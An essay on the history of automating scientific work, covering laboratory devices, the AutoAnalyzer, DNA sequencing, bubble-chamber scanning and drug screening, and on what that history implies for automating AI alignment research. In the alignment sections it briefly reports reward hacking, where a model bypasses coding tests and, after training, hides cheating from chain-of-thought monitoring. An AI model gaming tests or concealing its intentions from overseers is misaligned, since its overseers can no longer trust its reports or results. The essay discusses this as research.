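# The order in which scientific research has been automated, and what it suggests for AI alignment research

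## The claim and the parts of research it concerns

For most of the past century, scientists have been automating parts of their work. Instruments take readings unattended, robots move samples, and software searches data sets too large for a person to read. People have mostly still decided what to study and in what terms. AI systems can now attempt whole research projects, and some AI developers hope to use them for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. How reasonable that hope is depends partly on which parts of the work AI can take over, and when.

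The history of other sciences seems to offer a forecast. The argument goes like this:

1. In past sciences, machines took over execution and pattern-finding long before they did much theory-building.
2. Alignment research has corresponding parts: experiments on AI systems, and conceptual work that no experiment can settle in time.
3. Whatever caused the historical order is also at work in alignment research.
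4. So AI will take over the empirical part of alignment research well before the conceptual part.

Execution here means handling the samples or code for a specified experiment, running it and recording the result. Pattern-finding means searching recorded data for regularities, within a description of the data that people have chosen. Theory-building covers two activities. Formal work is calculation, derivation and proof inside a given theoretical framework. Concept formation is choosing or inventing the variables, categories and questions that people use to state a problem.

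The numbered version combines pieces that different writers have put forward separately. For the early part of the order, *Human-Machine Symbiosis, 50 Years On* (2007) names data collection and data integration as areas where automation had already had a major impact, with automated sky surveys gathering many terabytes a year. For the late part, King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, still counts the invention of concepts as an unresolved problem, although programs such as AM and EURISKO attempted it in the 1970s and 1980s. King worked on the first robot scientists and thinks machines can already do the individual components of science, so he is not a sceptic about automation.

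The first premise is doubtful as worded, because theory-building includes formal work, which machines began doing early. The Logic Theorist, a 1950s program, proved mathematical theorems. The magazine Communications of the ACM puts calculation first, then data mining, then machines that run experiments and use the results to choose new ones. So the premise could be true only if "theory-building" means concept formation.

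### Why the order matters

Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog in August 2026 expect that leading AI developers may eventually let AI agents (programs that plan and carry out long tasks independently) automate alignment research. The usual argument is that human developers will not make the necessary progress quickly enough without AI help. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* attributes this argument to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) describes the worry that if AI labour speeds up the building of more capable systems while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and scarce, they will probably run out of time.

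"Alignment research" in such a plan includes both experiments and conceptual work, though. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope that AIs will help people understand their situation, plan ahead and reduce the risks, but notes that many of the tasks involved "lack practical empirical feedback loops". If AI takes over the experiments first, anyone relying on the plan needs to know what work will still fall to people, and for how long. If conceptual work is automated six months later, a laboratory might only need to wait, but if the gap is ten years, it would have to start training people for conceptual work now, because automated experiments would produce results faster than anyone could interpret them.

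Worse, AI may start producing conceptual work before anyone can tell whether it is any good. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research on hard-to-supervise tasks will contain systematic, undetected errors, whether people or AI agents do it. A forecast of when AI will "take over" conceptual research therefore has to be about when it will produce work that people have grounds to trust.

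### Practice before theory is a different claim

The first premise is easily confused with another historical claim, that experiment and practical tinkering often came before theory. *Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022), an essay from a debate over whether researchers could solve alignment in advance by reasoning alone, makes that case with steam engines. Thomas Newcomen had a working engine in 1712, and James Watt greatly improved its efficiency half a century later. In the early 19th century, Carnot began to develop a theory of why such engines worked and what their limits were, and Gibbs gave it its full modern form in the 1870s. The essay puts theory's lag behind practice at 50 years on the most generous reading and more than 150 on the least generous. Practice also came before theory in steelmaking.

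The steam-engine story is about the order in which people learned things, whereas the argument about alignment depends on the order in which people delegated research to machines. Newcomen and Watt tinkered, and Carnot theorised, without handing any of that work to machines. Evidence about one order is not evidence about the other. Radio, for instance, came after Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, so it is an exception to the pattern of practice before theory, but it doesn't show whether machines took over experimenting before theorising. Similarly, a calculating machine does part of a theorist's work whether theory or experiment is ahead in the field at the time.

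The two claims also have different implications for alignment research. If practice usually leads, alignment researchers should get experimental evidence wherever they can, for example by inducing deception in current models that are too weak to be dangerous, as the essay recommends. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether people or machines will run the experiments, which only the claim about mechanisation addresses.

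### The steps of research, in one experiment

"Execution" and "theory-building" each cover several kinds of work, as a simple experiment shows. The antibiotic trimethoprim blocks dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme bacteria need to make the building blocks of DNA. Suppose a biochemist wants to measure this effect.

1. Choosing a question. The biochemist decides to find out how strongly the drug slows the enzyme, and not, say, whether the drug gets into the bacterium in the first place.
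2. Forming concepts. "How strongly" needs a quantity. Biochemists picture the drug competing with the enzyme's normal raw material, the substrate, for the same site on the enzyme. They express the drug's strength as an inhibition constant, Ki, which is smaller the more tightly the drug binds. Somebody had to invent the ideas of a binding site and of competition for it.
3. Deriving predictions. The picture implies an equation for the reaction rate: v = V × S / (Km × (1 + I/Ki) + S). Here S is the concentration of substrate, I the concentration of drug, V the maximum rate, and Km the substrate concentration that gives half the maximum rate when there is no drug. Some algebra then gives the drug concentration that halves the rate, known as the IC50: IC50 = Ki × (1 + S/Km).
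4. Designing an experiment. The biochemist picks the concentrations, the temperature and the number of repeats, and includes samples with no drug for comparison.
5. Executing it. Someone or something mixes the liquids, puts them in an instrument that measures absorbed light, and records how fast the absorption falls as the reaction uses up a light-absorbing ingredient.
6. Finding patterns. The readings become rates, the rates go on a plot against drug concentration, and a fitted curve yields the IC50.
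7. Judging what the result means. This can go wrong even when every reading is accurate. If one laboratory sets S equal to Km, its IC50 will be twice Ki. If another sets S at nine times Km, its IC50 will be ten times Ki. Their results for the same drug differ fivefold and neither laboratory has made a mistake.

The IC50 is a proxy, a quantity that people measure in place of the one that matters. Its validity, meaning how well it tracks the quantity that matters, depends on what the biochemist wanted to know. It is a fair guide to binding strength once the substrate concentration is fixed, but a poorer guide to whether the drug will cure an infection.

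In the argument's terms, steps 5 and 6 are execution and pattern-finding, step 3 is formal work, and steps 1 and 2 are concept formation. Designing the experiment and judging the result fit none of these categories, and the first premise does not cover them. This omission is awkward because those are the steps where someone has to ask whether the proxy is valid.

Alignment experiments have the same parts. Carlsmith's examples include a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score, for instance by bypassing the tests on a coding task. They took a model that writes out its reasoning before acting and trained it against the bad intentions that appeared in that reasoning. Somebody had to choose the question and decide what would count as cheating and as a displayed intention. Somebody or something had to run the training and tally the results.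 Baker and colleagues found that such training hides reward hacking without removing it. Displayed intentions were no longer a valid proxy for cheating, so counting them alone would have made the training look successful.

### What "automated" means

In ordinary speech an instrument that reads a tray of samples is automated, and so is a program that decides which drug to test next. Three questions separate such cases: what do people supply, what does the machine decide, and who checks the output? They condense a longer list by Coley, Eyke and Jensen (2020), in *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I*, who ask, among other things, how broad the goal is, how tightly people have constrained the search, how the system selects its experiments, and who or what interprets the results. For three machines that might help with the enzyme experiment, the answers look like this:

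| Machine | What people supply | What the machine decides | Who checks the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument that reads a tray of samples | The samples, the wavelength, the timing | Nothing | A person, against the samples with no drug |
| Curve-fitting program | The readings and the equation | The IC50 that fits best | A person, by inspecting the fit |
| Program that picks the next compound to test | The candidate compounds, the test, the goal of a low IC50 | Which compounds to test, and in what order | The test checks each prediction; people check that a low IC50 is worth having |

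All three machines could run unattended, but only the last makes a choice that a chemist would recognise as scientific. Even then, people set the limits of the hypothesis space it searches, which is the set of possible answers it is built to consider. Coley and colleagues compare a toy car that sets its own speed along a slotted track with a self-driving car in a city. Both cars cope with their environments, but those environments are hardly comparable.

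Published accounts tend to leave out what people supply. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) criticizes researchers for often glossing over the substantial manual work of specifying the objective, defining the search space and narrowing it to the part worth exploring. King lists similar work for predictive AI in science, where people generally define the problem, decide the form of the inputs and outputs, select the training data and set the measure of success.

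Checking also has two levels, which *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* distinguishes with terms from engineering: verification ("did we build the system right?") and validation ("did we build the right system?"). For example, inspecting the fit of a curve is verification, and asking whether the IC50 was the right thing to measure is validation. The essay suggests that AI systems could help verify alignment work but expresses much more doubt about validation.

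Some surveys put all this on a single scale. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), for example, grades systems from L0 to L4 by autonomy. Such a scale is useful for comparing systems, but two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how much they rely on the people who set them up, and the historical argument depends mainly on that difference.

### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The words "empirical" and "conceptual" in the conclusion come from a different way of dividing research. Carlsmith sorts it by how people evaluate it.

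In "number-go-up" work, the main test is whether a well-defined metric improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. In "normal science", which covers fields such as biology and physics, evaluators ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was informative, whether a hypothesis fits the other data, and what it predicts. He thinks humanity has a fairly good record of answering these, and he credits experimental feedback and formal methods such as mathematical proof. Neither helps much in "conceptual research", where people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and can't check it against a known answer in time to be useful. His central examples are philosophy and futurism, where he thinks humanity's record is a good deal weaker and disagreements persist.

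This sorting depends on how well people can evaluate the work, not on how much skill it takes. Mathematics counts as normal science because people are good at checking it. Relativity, which Carlsmith calls a giant conceptual breakthrough, also counts, because physicists could evaluate it through its predictions and its mathematics.

Empirical alignment research is alignment research whose results people can judge by experiments on AI systems. It includes the study of reward hacking above and tests of whether weak supervision can bring out a stronger model's abilities. Conceptual alignment research is alignment research that people can judge only by thought and argument, because neither experiment nor formal proof can settle the question when they need the judgement. It includes identifying threats that no current system poses and assembling an overall case that a system is safe. The timing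 matters because work can change category. Carlsmith notes that discussions of deceptive AI, once purely theoretical, have become partly testable as models have improved.

An older division looks similar but sorts research by method. adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, used "conceptual" for work that clarifies ideas such as deception and power-seeking, and "applied" for work that tests those ideas and adapts existing machine-learning methods. Clarifying what "deception" means is conceptual under this division, but would count as empirical under Carlsmith's if an experiment could soon show whether the clarification was useful.

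Carlsmith expects empirical alignment research to be the easier part to automate, but he argues from humanity's record of evaluating science, not from the order in which parts of science were automated.

Carlsmith's categories also fit the first premise badly, because that premise divides research by step, while the conclusion divides it by how it is evaluated. In the example of the laboratories whose IC50s differ fivefold, it takes conceptual thought to see that the two numbers measure different things. Yet repeating the experiment at matching substrate concentrations would settle the matter, so by Carlsmith's test the whole episode is normal science. Conversely, he lists a 2016 attempt to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty as conceptual research, although it contains plenty of mathematics, presumably because a proof can show that a theorem follows but not that the formalism captures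 what alignment needs.

Every empirical project involves all seven steps, including the choice of question and concepts. So even if the history carried over to alignment perfectly, it would support a narrower conclusion than the one stated, namely that AI would run alignment experiments and find patterns in the results well before it chose the concepts those experiments depend on. People would still have much to do in empirical alignment research as well as in conceptual research.

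## Automatic measurement and laboratory robots

Machines gradually took over the execution of experiments, starting with tedious tasks. According to *The first 110 years of laboratory automation* (2012), the earliest mention of automation in the American chemical literature is an 1875 announcement of a device that washed filtrates unattended. *From manual beginnings to an automated revolution* credits the device to Thaddeus Stevens, a professor of analytical chemistry in Indiana. The device dripped water through filter paper at a controlled rate, so nobody had to pour it by hand.

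Before the Second World War, users built most automatic laboratory devices themselves, each for a single task, usually filtering, percolating or washing. A few companies sold machines, including large grinders for coal samples. Power stations began to measure carbon dioxide automatically around 1900, and by the First World War companies were selling instruments that detected gases through changes in electrical conductivity.

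The automatic titrators of the early 1930s replaced a chemist's observation as well as labour. To measure the acid in a sample, a chemist adds alkali a little at a time until a dye changes colour, then calculates the amount of acid from the volume of alkali used. In the automatic version, a photoelectric cell detected the colour change, so the titrator could stop at the right moment by itself. A chemist still had to choose the alkali, its concentration, the dye and the colour that marked the end beforehand.

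### The AutoAnalyzer

Leonard Skeggs ran the clinical chemistry laboratory of a US veterans' hospital from 1948, with four technicians. In *Leonard T. Skeggs, PhD*, an autobiographical sketch on the website of ADLM, a professional society, he recalls learning from control samples that the laboratory's results were unreliable and often misleading. To automate the work, he thought of doing the analyses in a flowing stream, with one sample behind another in the same tube. His boss lent him $5,000, most of which went on legal expenses, and he built four models. Technicon began selling the machine in 1956 as the AutoAnalyzer.

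*Automation in the Clinical Chemistry Laboratory* (Hainline, 1963) describes how an automatic analyzer measured glucose in blood. A technician arranged small cups of blood on a turntable. A bent tube dipped into each cup for a set time, so that it drew a fixed volume, then lifted and drew in air before the next cup arrived. Rollers squeezed the blood along flexible tubing, where it met a solution of potassium cyanide. The width of each liquid's tube determined how much of it flowed. Air bubbles divided the stream into short segments, which helped the liquids mix and stopped them from clinging to the tube walls.

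The stream then ran along one side of a cellophane membrane. Glucose could pass through the membrane into a second stream, which contained yellow potassium ferricyanide. Proteins, which can interfere with a test, could not pass through and went to waste. The second stream spent about seven minutes in a glass coil at 95 °C, where the glucose turned the ferricyanide into a colourless compound, so more glucose left the liquid less yellow. Finally the liquid flowed between a lamp and a photocell, and a pen traced the changes in absorbed light on a strip of paper, drawing a peak for each cup.

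To convert the height of a peak into a glucose concentration, the technician also loaded cups of standard solutions with known amounts of glucose, drew a curve through their readings and read each patient's value off the curve. Bonini points out that standards and samples travelled through the same stream. If the pump ran slightly slow all morning, it therefore affected both alike, and the comparison still held.

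In theory the AutoAnalyzer could process 60 samples an hour. Hainline gives the practical limit as 50 specimens, because standards and blanks took up some of the places. At that rate about six specimens would be in the heating coil at any moment, and because they overlapped, a slow reaction did not reduce the number processed per hour. According to the Royal College of Pathologists, most such tests needed a team of technicians before the AutoAnalyzer, and afterwards one technician could supervise the whole run. A manual rate for glucose is harder to find, but a trade article in BioProcess International estimates that an efficient technician in 1960 could screen perhaps 100 samples a day. Its example is breast tissue, so the comparison is rough, but an AutoAnalyzer could have processed 100 blood specimens in two hours.

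People made all the choices for the machine. They gave it a fixed protocol (in the form of tubing and reagents), a calibration standard, and a quantity to measure that doctors already knew how to use. According to IBMS, the British professional body for biomedical scientists, laboratories rapidly adopted it for measuring glucose, urea, creatinine, calcium and uric acid, all of which were routine requests.

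People also had to notice when something went wrong. Hainline warned that users tended to "surrender surveillance" to the machine and to trust the manufacturer over the experience of their own chemists. By 1963 an attachment could print the results directly, which prevented mistakes in reading the pen recorder's peaks. Hainline still saw value in keeping the recorder too, because an oddly shaped peak could help diagnose a fault.

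### Robot arms

A rival machine, the Bench-Top Robot Chemist, worked more like a human chemist than the AutoAnalyzer did. It pipetted samples into test tubes, added reagents, and then washed and dried the tubes. Hainline thought it better for tests that needed long waits or high heat. But being so mechanical limited its versatility and made it harder to repair.

Something similar happened with the laboratory robots of the 1980s. Olsen's *A Short History of Laboratory Robotics* names Zymark, a Massachusetts company, as the first major supplier. Zymark went on to build more than 2,500 systems. Steve Hamilton, an analytical chemist, told BioProcess International that an early attempt had Zymark's robot mix reagents by rotating its "wrist" and tipping the contents into a test tube. This was too slow, and within a few years laboratories had settled on a different arrangement, in which purpose-built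 workstations dispense, mix and measure while the robot arm carries samples between them. Drug companies later used this arrangement to screen large collections of compounds.

Olsen's first rule of automation is to simplify the process, since automating an awkward manual procedure will not make a laboratory more efficient. So even automating execution required some scientific judgement, because somebody had to work out which parts of the manual procedure mattered to the result and which were needed only because a person was doing the work by hand.

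### The DNA sequencer

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means finding the order of the bases. The first automated sequencers, in the 1980s, used chain termination, a method Frederick Sanger's laboratory had published in 1977.

The method copies a strand of DNA with an enzyme that adds one base at a time. The chemist supplies normal bases and a small amount of altered ones. When the enzyme adds an altered base, that copy stops growing. Because this happens at random, the test tube ends up with copies of every length. If the full copy would begin GATC, the shortest copies will read G, GA, GAT and GATC. The chemist can then work out the sequence by sorting the copies by length and identifying the last base of each.

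At first chemists did this by eye. They labelled the copies radioactively, ran a separate reaction for each of the four altered bases, and put the results in four neighbouring lanes of a gel, where short copies travel faster than long ones. Then they read the order of the bands from an X-ray film.

The automated version used fluorescent dyes in place of radioactivity. Each final base had its own colour, so all four sets of copies could share a lane. Near the end of the lane, a laser made the dyes glow and a detector recorded the colours. The shortest copies arrived first, so the colours appeared in the order of the bases. eLabNext's *Why does life sciences still use paper lab notebooks* dates the AB370A, an early commercial machine, to 1986.

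The detector's output was a set of overlapping curves, which software had to turn into letters, a step called base-calling. This was difficult late in a run, when the peaks blurred together because a copy 600 bases long travels at almost the same speed as one 601 bases long. Later base-calling programs also estimated how likely each letter was to be wrong. The usual measure is the Phred score, Q = −10 × log10(p), where p is the probability of an error. A score of 20 means one error in a hundred. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, calls that score the community standard for a high-quality base. Programmers calibrated the scores on DNA whose sequence they already knew, which served the same purpose as the AutoAnalyzer's glucose solutions.

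From 2001 to 2022, NHGRI tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funded. DataHub's copy of the series, *Genome Sequencing Costs*, shows the cost of sequencing one human genome falling from about $95 million to about $500. NHGRI assumed a genome of 3,000 million bases, with each base read six times in the early years and 30 times on most later instruments. On those assumptions, the cost of reading each base fell even more, from about half a cent per base to about half a cent per million bases.

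This spectacular fall is easy to overinterpret. The series begins some 15 years after the first commercial automated sequencers, so it cannot show how much money was saved by moving from manual to automatic work. The steepest drop, from around $3 million per genome in January 2008 to around $750,000 in October, came when the centres switched from Sanger's chemistry to methods that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel. The figures include labour, reagents, instruments and initial data processing, but exclude assembling the fragments into a genome, identifying variants and interpreting the results, so they don't measure how much cheaper it has become to understand a genome.

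### The thermometer argument

People had worked out what was worth measuring before anyone built these machines. *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, bases an argument about alignment on this point. The argument concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. One proposal for automating interpretability is to have people examine parts of a neural network and write down what each part seems to do, then train another network to produce similar explanations.

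The post compares this with making a thermometer by having many people touch many things and report how hot each one feels, then training a network to imitate their reports. The device would automate an observation, but it would be much less useful to scientists than an ordinary thermometer.

An ordinary thermometer gives a single number, which people can compare with other readings without arguing about what "quite hot" means. They can also use it to predict that when two objects touch, the one with the higher reading will cool and the other will warm up, which holds for a very wide range of objects. Someone had to discover that one number could be used in these ways. On this argument, most of a thermometer's value comes from that discovery rather than from the automation.

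The history of chemical analysis fits the argument. *Experience Generalized* (2025) describes a test for arsenic that James Marsh published in 1836. The chemist had to recognise a change in the colour of a flame and a metallic deposit on cold glass, and could confirm the result by a smell like garlic. The mass spectrometer eventually replaced this test. It sorts charged atoms by the ratio of their mass to their charge rather than imitating the chemist's senses, and in one run it can detect arsenic along with potassium, zinc, copper and several other elements. It could replace many separate tests because physicists had found a property that distinguishes elements in general.

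It is less clear whether most of the value comes from the discovery. Biologists knew that the order of bases in DNA mattered long before they could afford to read much of it, and a roughly million-fold fall in the cost of sequencing allowed projects that no discovery could have made possible alone. It may not make sense to divide the credit between the discovery and cheaper measurement, since neither is worth much without the other. The argument is stronger as a claim about order, that people had to find a quantity worth measuring before it was worthwhile to automate the measurement. Even this claim has exceptions. Thermometers were in use well before Joseph Black distinguished heat from temperature in the 18th century, and he used them to do it.

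Some readers of the post objected to the analogy. One objection was that people can measure temperature and weight coherently because they understand the laws those quantities obey, and there may be no such laws for the things alignment researchers care about. Another was that some attributes exist only in people's heads. If the question is how hot something *feels*, a finger is a good instrument, and human reports may be the most valid measure. One reply was that it is often unclear what human reports measure, so it is hard to tell which kinds of deception they would catch.

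The second objection seems right for questions such as whether an answer is polite. It is much weaker for the question of whether a model is deceiving someone, because successful deception misleads the people whose reports would be used to measure it.

### The dispute over bubble-chamber photographs

A bubble chamber is a tank of superheated liquid in which a charged particle leaves a trail of bubbles for cameras to photograph. In the late 1950s and 1960s, these chambers produced far more photographs than physicists could personally examine. Hough (1962), in *A Computer Learns To See*, put the output of a single chamber at up to several million exposures a year. A typical experiment needed about 100,000 exposures to find a few tens or hundreds of events of interest.

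Handling the film involved scanning the pictures for interesting events and measuring the exact positions of the tracks, since a track's curvature in a magnetic field gives the particle's momentum. Measuring had a well-defined answer, and physicists broadly agreed on giving as much of it as possible to machines, but they disagreed about doing the same with scanning.

Luis Alvarez's group at Berkeley kept people at the scanning table and built machines to help them. *SMP-1 Scanning and Measuring Projector* (Alvarez, Davey and colleagues, 1962) describes one of these machines. The operator scanned the film and indicated roughly where a track ran, and the machine then recorded the track's points accurately (Munson, 1963, *The Scanning and Measuring Projector*). Large laboratories employed many such operators. Madeleine Znoy, who scanned film at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory,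 recalls the job as "true detective work" in CERN's *Tracing particles*.

Hough, at Brookhaven National Laboratory, wanted a system that could eventually do without human scanners. His machine swept a tiny spot of light across the whole photograph and sent the position of every bubble to a computer. At first, a person had to make a few rough measurements of each interesting track, so Hough needed scanners as much as Alvarez did. The computer drew a band around these measurements, called a road, and ignored the bubbles outside it.

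But some of his colleagues were already writing programs that used no roads. George Rabinowitz's program found pieces of track in a photograph in about five seconds by joining up bubbles that lay close together. It did not check whether three tracks met at a point, which is the kind of feature physicists look for to recognise a collision or a decay. Hough called this kind of scanning "very imperfect" and marvelled at how easily people did it. He also thought the attempt was instructive, since a list of operations that picks out a pattern is close to a definition of recognising that pattern.

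The historian Peter Galison thinks speed and cost were not the only issues. His *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (1992) describes each solution to the flood of pictures as also an argument about what it meant to be a physicist, a scientist and a human being.

A physicist who hands over the scanning might miss a discovery like one made in 1956, when Alvarez's group still looked through its own film. The physicists were recording only events involving strange particles, a recently discovered family, but several of them noticed odd events in which a negative particle came to rest and a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, shot out. The muon's track was always about the same length, which the obvious explanation could not account for, and there was often a small gap before it began. The cause turned out to be nuclear fusion. A muon had stopped in the liquid hydrogen and pulled an ordinary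 hydrogen nucleus and a heavier one so close together that they fused, and the energy released threw the muon out again.

Nobody had put this on a list of things to look for, so a person or program scanning strictly from a list would probably have passed over it. The physicists had themselves passed over many of the tracks with gaps because they unconsciously assumed that the two parts were unrelated.

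Physicists were not always good judges of patterns either. Alvarez's group later used a program to generate a hundred graphs of random variation around a smooth curve through an experiment's data. The group would mix in the real graph and ask physicists which ones showed a significant bump, a possible sign of a new particle. The first time, the experimenter did not know that his own graph was included. He had been confident of his bump, but he picked two of the random graphs and dismissed the real one.

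## High-throughput screening of drug candidates

Like bubble-chamber physicists looking for a few events of interest among many photographs, drug companies have to find a few useful compounds among many that do nothing. Since the late 1980s they have often used high-throughput screening, in which machines test a large collection of compounds for an effect that might help against a disease. Screening is a good case for studying what happens when experiments become much cheaper, because the number of new drugs that regulators approve provides an independent measure of success.

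### A screening campaign, step by step

Suppose a company wants an antibiotic that works as trimethoprim does, by blocking an enzyme that bacteria need. A campaign might go like this:

1. Choosing a target. Biologists pick the molecule that the drug should act on, in this case the enzyme. Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of early drug discovery*, point out that it may take many years to gather enough evidence for a target to justify a costly programme.
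2. Building an assay. An assay is a test that gives a reading for each compound, such as how fast the enzyme works when the compound is present. Biologists usually design assays to study a protein, and *Abstracts of papers presented at the ISLAR*, from a 1996 conference on laboratory automation, describes such assays as too laborious for screening. Somebody has to redesign them to be fast, cheap and reliable.
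3. Assembling a library, which is the collection of compounds to test. *High-throughput screening of nanoparticles in drug delivery* puts the libraries of most big companies at between half a million and four million compounds.
4. Filling microplates. A microplate is a plastic tray with 96, 384 or 1,536 small wells that serve as test tubes. Some wells get no compound, or get one that is known to block the enzyme, for comparison.
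5. Running the plates. Robots add the enzyme and the other ingredients, wait for the reaction, and pass each plate to an instrument that reads every well.
6. Setting a hit threshold. People decide how far a reading has to differ from the wells with no compound before it counts as a hit.
7. Confirming the hits. The laboratory tests them again, usually at several concentrations, and runs counter-screens, which are different assays that help to expose misleading hits. For example, if the instrument measures absorbed light, a coloured compound can look as if it had slowed the enzyme.
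8. Choosing a lead. Chemists select a confirmed hit that seems worth improving and make variants of it that are stronger, safer or easier for the body to absorb. The best variant goes on to animal tests and clinical trials.

The screen itself takes weeks or months. Hughes and colleagues estimate that taking a drug from idea to launch takes 12 to 15 years and costs more than a billion dollars.

Machines do nearly all of step 5 and much of the repetitive work in steps 4 and 7. Once people have set the threshold, a program can apply it. The machines in an ordinary screen don't choose what to test next, because they test the whole library. Eve, a later robot scientist, did make such choices.

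### From 800 compounds a week to a million

Until the 1980s, a single facility could screen 10 to 100 compounds a week, according to Lab Manager's *Evolution of Ultra-High-Throughput Screening*. *Origin and evolution of high throughput screening* (Pereira and Williams, 2007) describes the change at Pfizer's site in Groton, Connecticut, where the company had been testing fermentation broths for useful natural products. In 1986 Pfizer replaced the broths with synthetic compounds dissolved in a common solvent, dimethyl sulphoxide. It used 96-well plates and cut the volume of each test to between 50 and 100 microlitres, or a drop or two. At first it screened 800 compounds a week.

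*The impact of automation on drug discovery*, in European Pharmaceutical Review, reports that the highest rate presented at a 1992 screening conference was 9,216 samples a day, or 96 plates of 96 wells each, and that throughput then grew about tenfold in ten years. By around 2007, laboratories could routinely test a million samples a week, more than a thousand times Pfizer's starting rate.

Robots account for only part of the gains in screening. Denser plates had smaller wells, which saved material, and scheduling software that could recover from errors arrived in the mid-1990s. Separate workstations, with people carrying plates between them, could match the throughput of a fully automated system with only a modest increase in staff, though the automated system could control timing more precisely and run for longer.

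Making compounds had become faster too. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes a 2012 estimate that new methods raised the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times through the 1980s and 1990s. The 1996 conference abstract reports that, as a result, testing compounds had replaced making them as the slow step.

*Patient-derived stem cells* describes how some companies hoped eventually to test about 100 million theoretical compounds against every possible human target, which would have required as many as a trillion assays. At a million assays a week, a trillion would take about 19,000 years. Even with faster robots, people still had to choose which small fraction of the possible experiments to run.

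The robots could also influence which targets a company chose. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that a system specialised for one type of assay pays for itself only if the company has enough similar targets to run on it, and that this can lead to "prioritization decisions driven by convenience". A company that had automated step 5 might then choose its targets in step 1 to suit the machine.

### Why most hits are false

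A screen can be very accurate and still produce mostly false hits, because active compounds are rare. Suppose a library has 1,000,000 compounds, of which 100 block the enzyme. The assay detects 80% of the active compounds and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the inactive ones.

- True hits: 100 × 0.8 = 80.
- False hits: 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.
- Share of hits that are real: 80 / 1,080 ≈ 7%.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is already strict. If the readings for inactive compounds are normally distributed, it requires a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations from their mean.

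Screening more compounds of the same kind does not raise the share of hits that are real. A library of ten million with the same proportion of active compounds would give about 800 true hits and 10,000 false ones, so the share would still be 7%. In a library of one million, reducing the false-positive rate to 0.01% would give 80 true hits and 100 false ones, raising the share to 44%.

Companies deal with false hits by repeating the test. If every false hit came from random error, such as a badly filled well, retesting all 1,080 hits would leave 64 true ones and about one false one. But a coloured compound that produces a false hit will do so every time the same assay is run. Laboratories therefore also need counter-screens, and before they can design one, somebody has to think about how the assay could produce false hits.

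All 80 real hits in this example block an enzyme in a plastic well, which is only a proxy for curing an infection. Retesting makes the measurement of enzyme blocking more reliable, but it doesn't make blocking the enzyme a better predictor of a cure.

### Eroom's law

Companies produced fewer drugs per dollar as screening improved, which suggests that a lack of cheap experiments was not the main obstacle to drug discovery. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve exponentially. Over sixty years, this is a fall of about a hundredfold, the figure Scannell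 gives in a later essay for the OECD.

The 2012 paper, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises, proposes four main causes:

- New drugs compete with old ones, many of which are now good and cheap. Scannell and colleagues call this the "better than the Beatles" problem, because a new songwriter would struggle if all the Beatles' songs were free and nobody ever tired of them.
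- Regulators have become more cautious. When a drug turns out to be harmful they add requirements, which they seldom remove later.
- Companies tended to throw money at research, adding people and projects in the hope of beating their rivals.
- Companies and scientists overestimated how much basic research and brute-force screening would raise the chance that a compound works safely in patients.

Only the last of these explanations is about screening. Timing also limits how much of the decline screening could have caused. The nine-year rule implies that output per dollar had already halved four times by 1986, when Pfizer began screening, and machines that did not yet exist can't have caused that sixteenfold fall. The decline then continued for more than two decades, so cheap screening evidently did not reverse it. Screening may have slowed the decline, but there is no drug industry without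 screening to compare with.

The decline may have stopped around 2010. Scannell and Bosley saw what looked like a real rise in approvals from about 2012. They credit better models of particular cancers and of rare diseases with strong, simple genetic causes, where it is easier to tell whether a laboratory test corresponds to the disease in patients. *Breaking Eroom's law* (2020), which Scannell co-wrote, argued that output per dollar had started to recover.

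That recovery is compatible with the view that validity was the problem, but it is hard to tell how far it extends. A drug for a rare disease counts as one approval, just as a drug for heart disease does, so the measure can improve while drugs for common diseases remain as difficult to develop as before. Also, if development takes 12 to 15 years, a drug approved in 2026 typically started as an idea between 2011 and 2014, so approvals up to 2026 provide very little evidence about the effect of the AI tools that companies have adopted since.

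### GlaxoSmithKline's search for antibiotics

After scientists published the first complete genome of a bacterium in 1995, drug companies could search all of a bacterium's genes for those it could not live without, then screen for compounds that blocked the proteins those genes encode. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007) reports that GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns in seven years.

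GSK's 70 campaigns produced five leads. Vallance (2014), then head of research at GSK, compared this 7% success rate with an industry average of 80% across all areas of medicine. Pfizer did no better, with four leads from 62 screens. Vallance's summary was that good targets were plentiful but leads were hard to find.

Pompliano (2007), in *Antibacterial discovery*, made the same point in the subtitle of a talk, "It's not about the target". He said that genome sequencing had taught biologists a great deal about bacteria but had not yet put a single novel antibacterial drug into the industry's pipeline.

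A major reason was that the compounds could not get into the bacteria. *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery* (Lewis, 2013) names this as one of the problems that defeated high-throughput screening for antibiotics. The biochemist in the trimethoprim experiment set aside the question of whether the drug gets into the bacterium, and GSK did the same in its screens, most of which used enzymes. An enzyme in a well has no cell around it, whereas many bacteria have two membranes as well as pumps that expel foreign substances. A compound can therefore strongly inhibit an enzyme in a screen but fail as an antibiotic because it can't reach that enzyme inside the bacterium.

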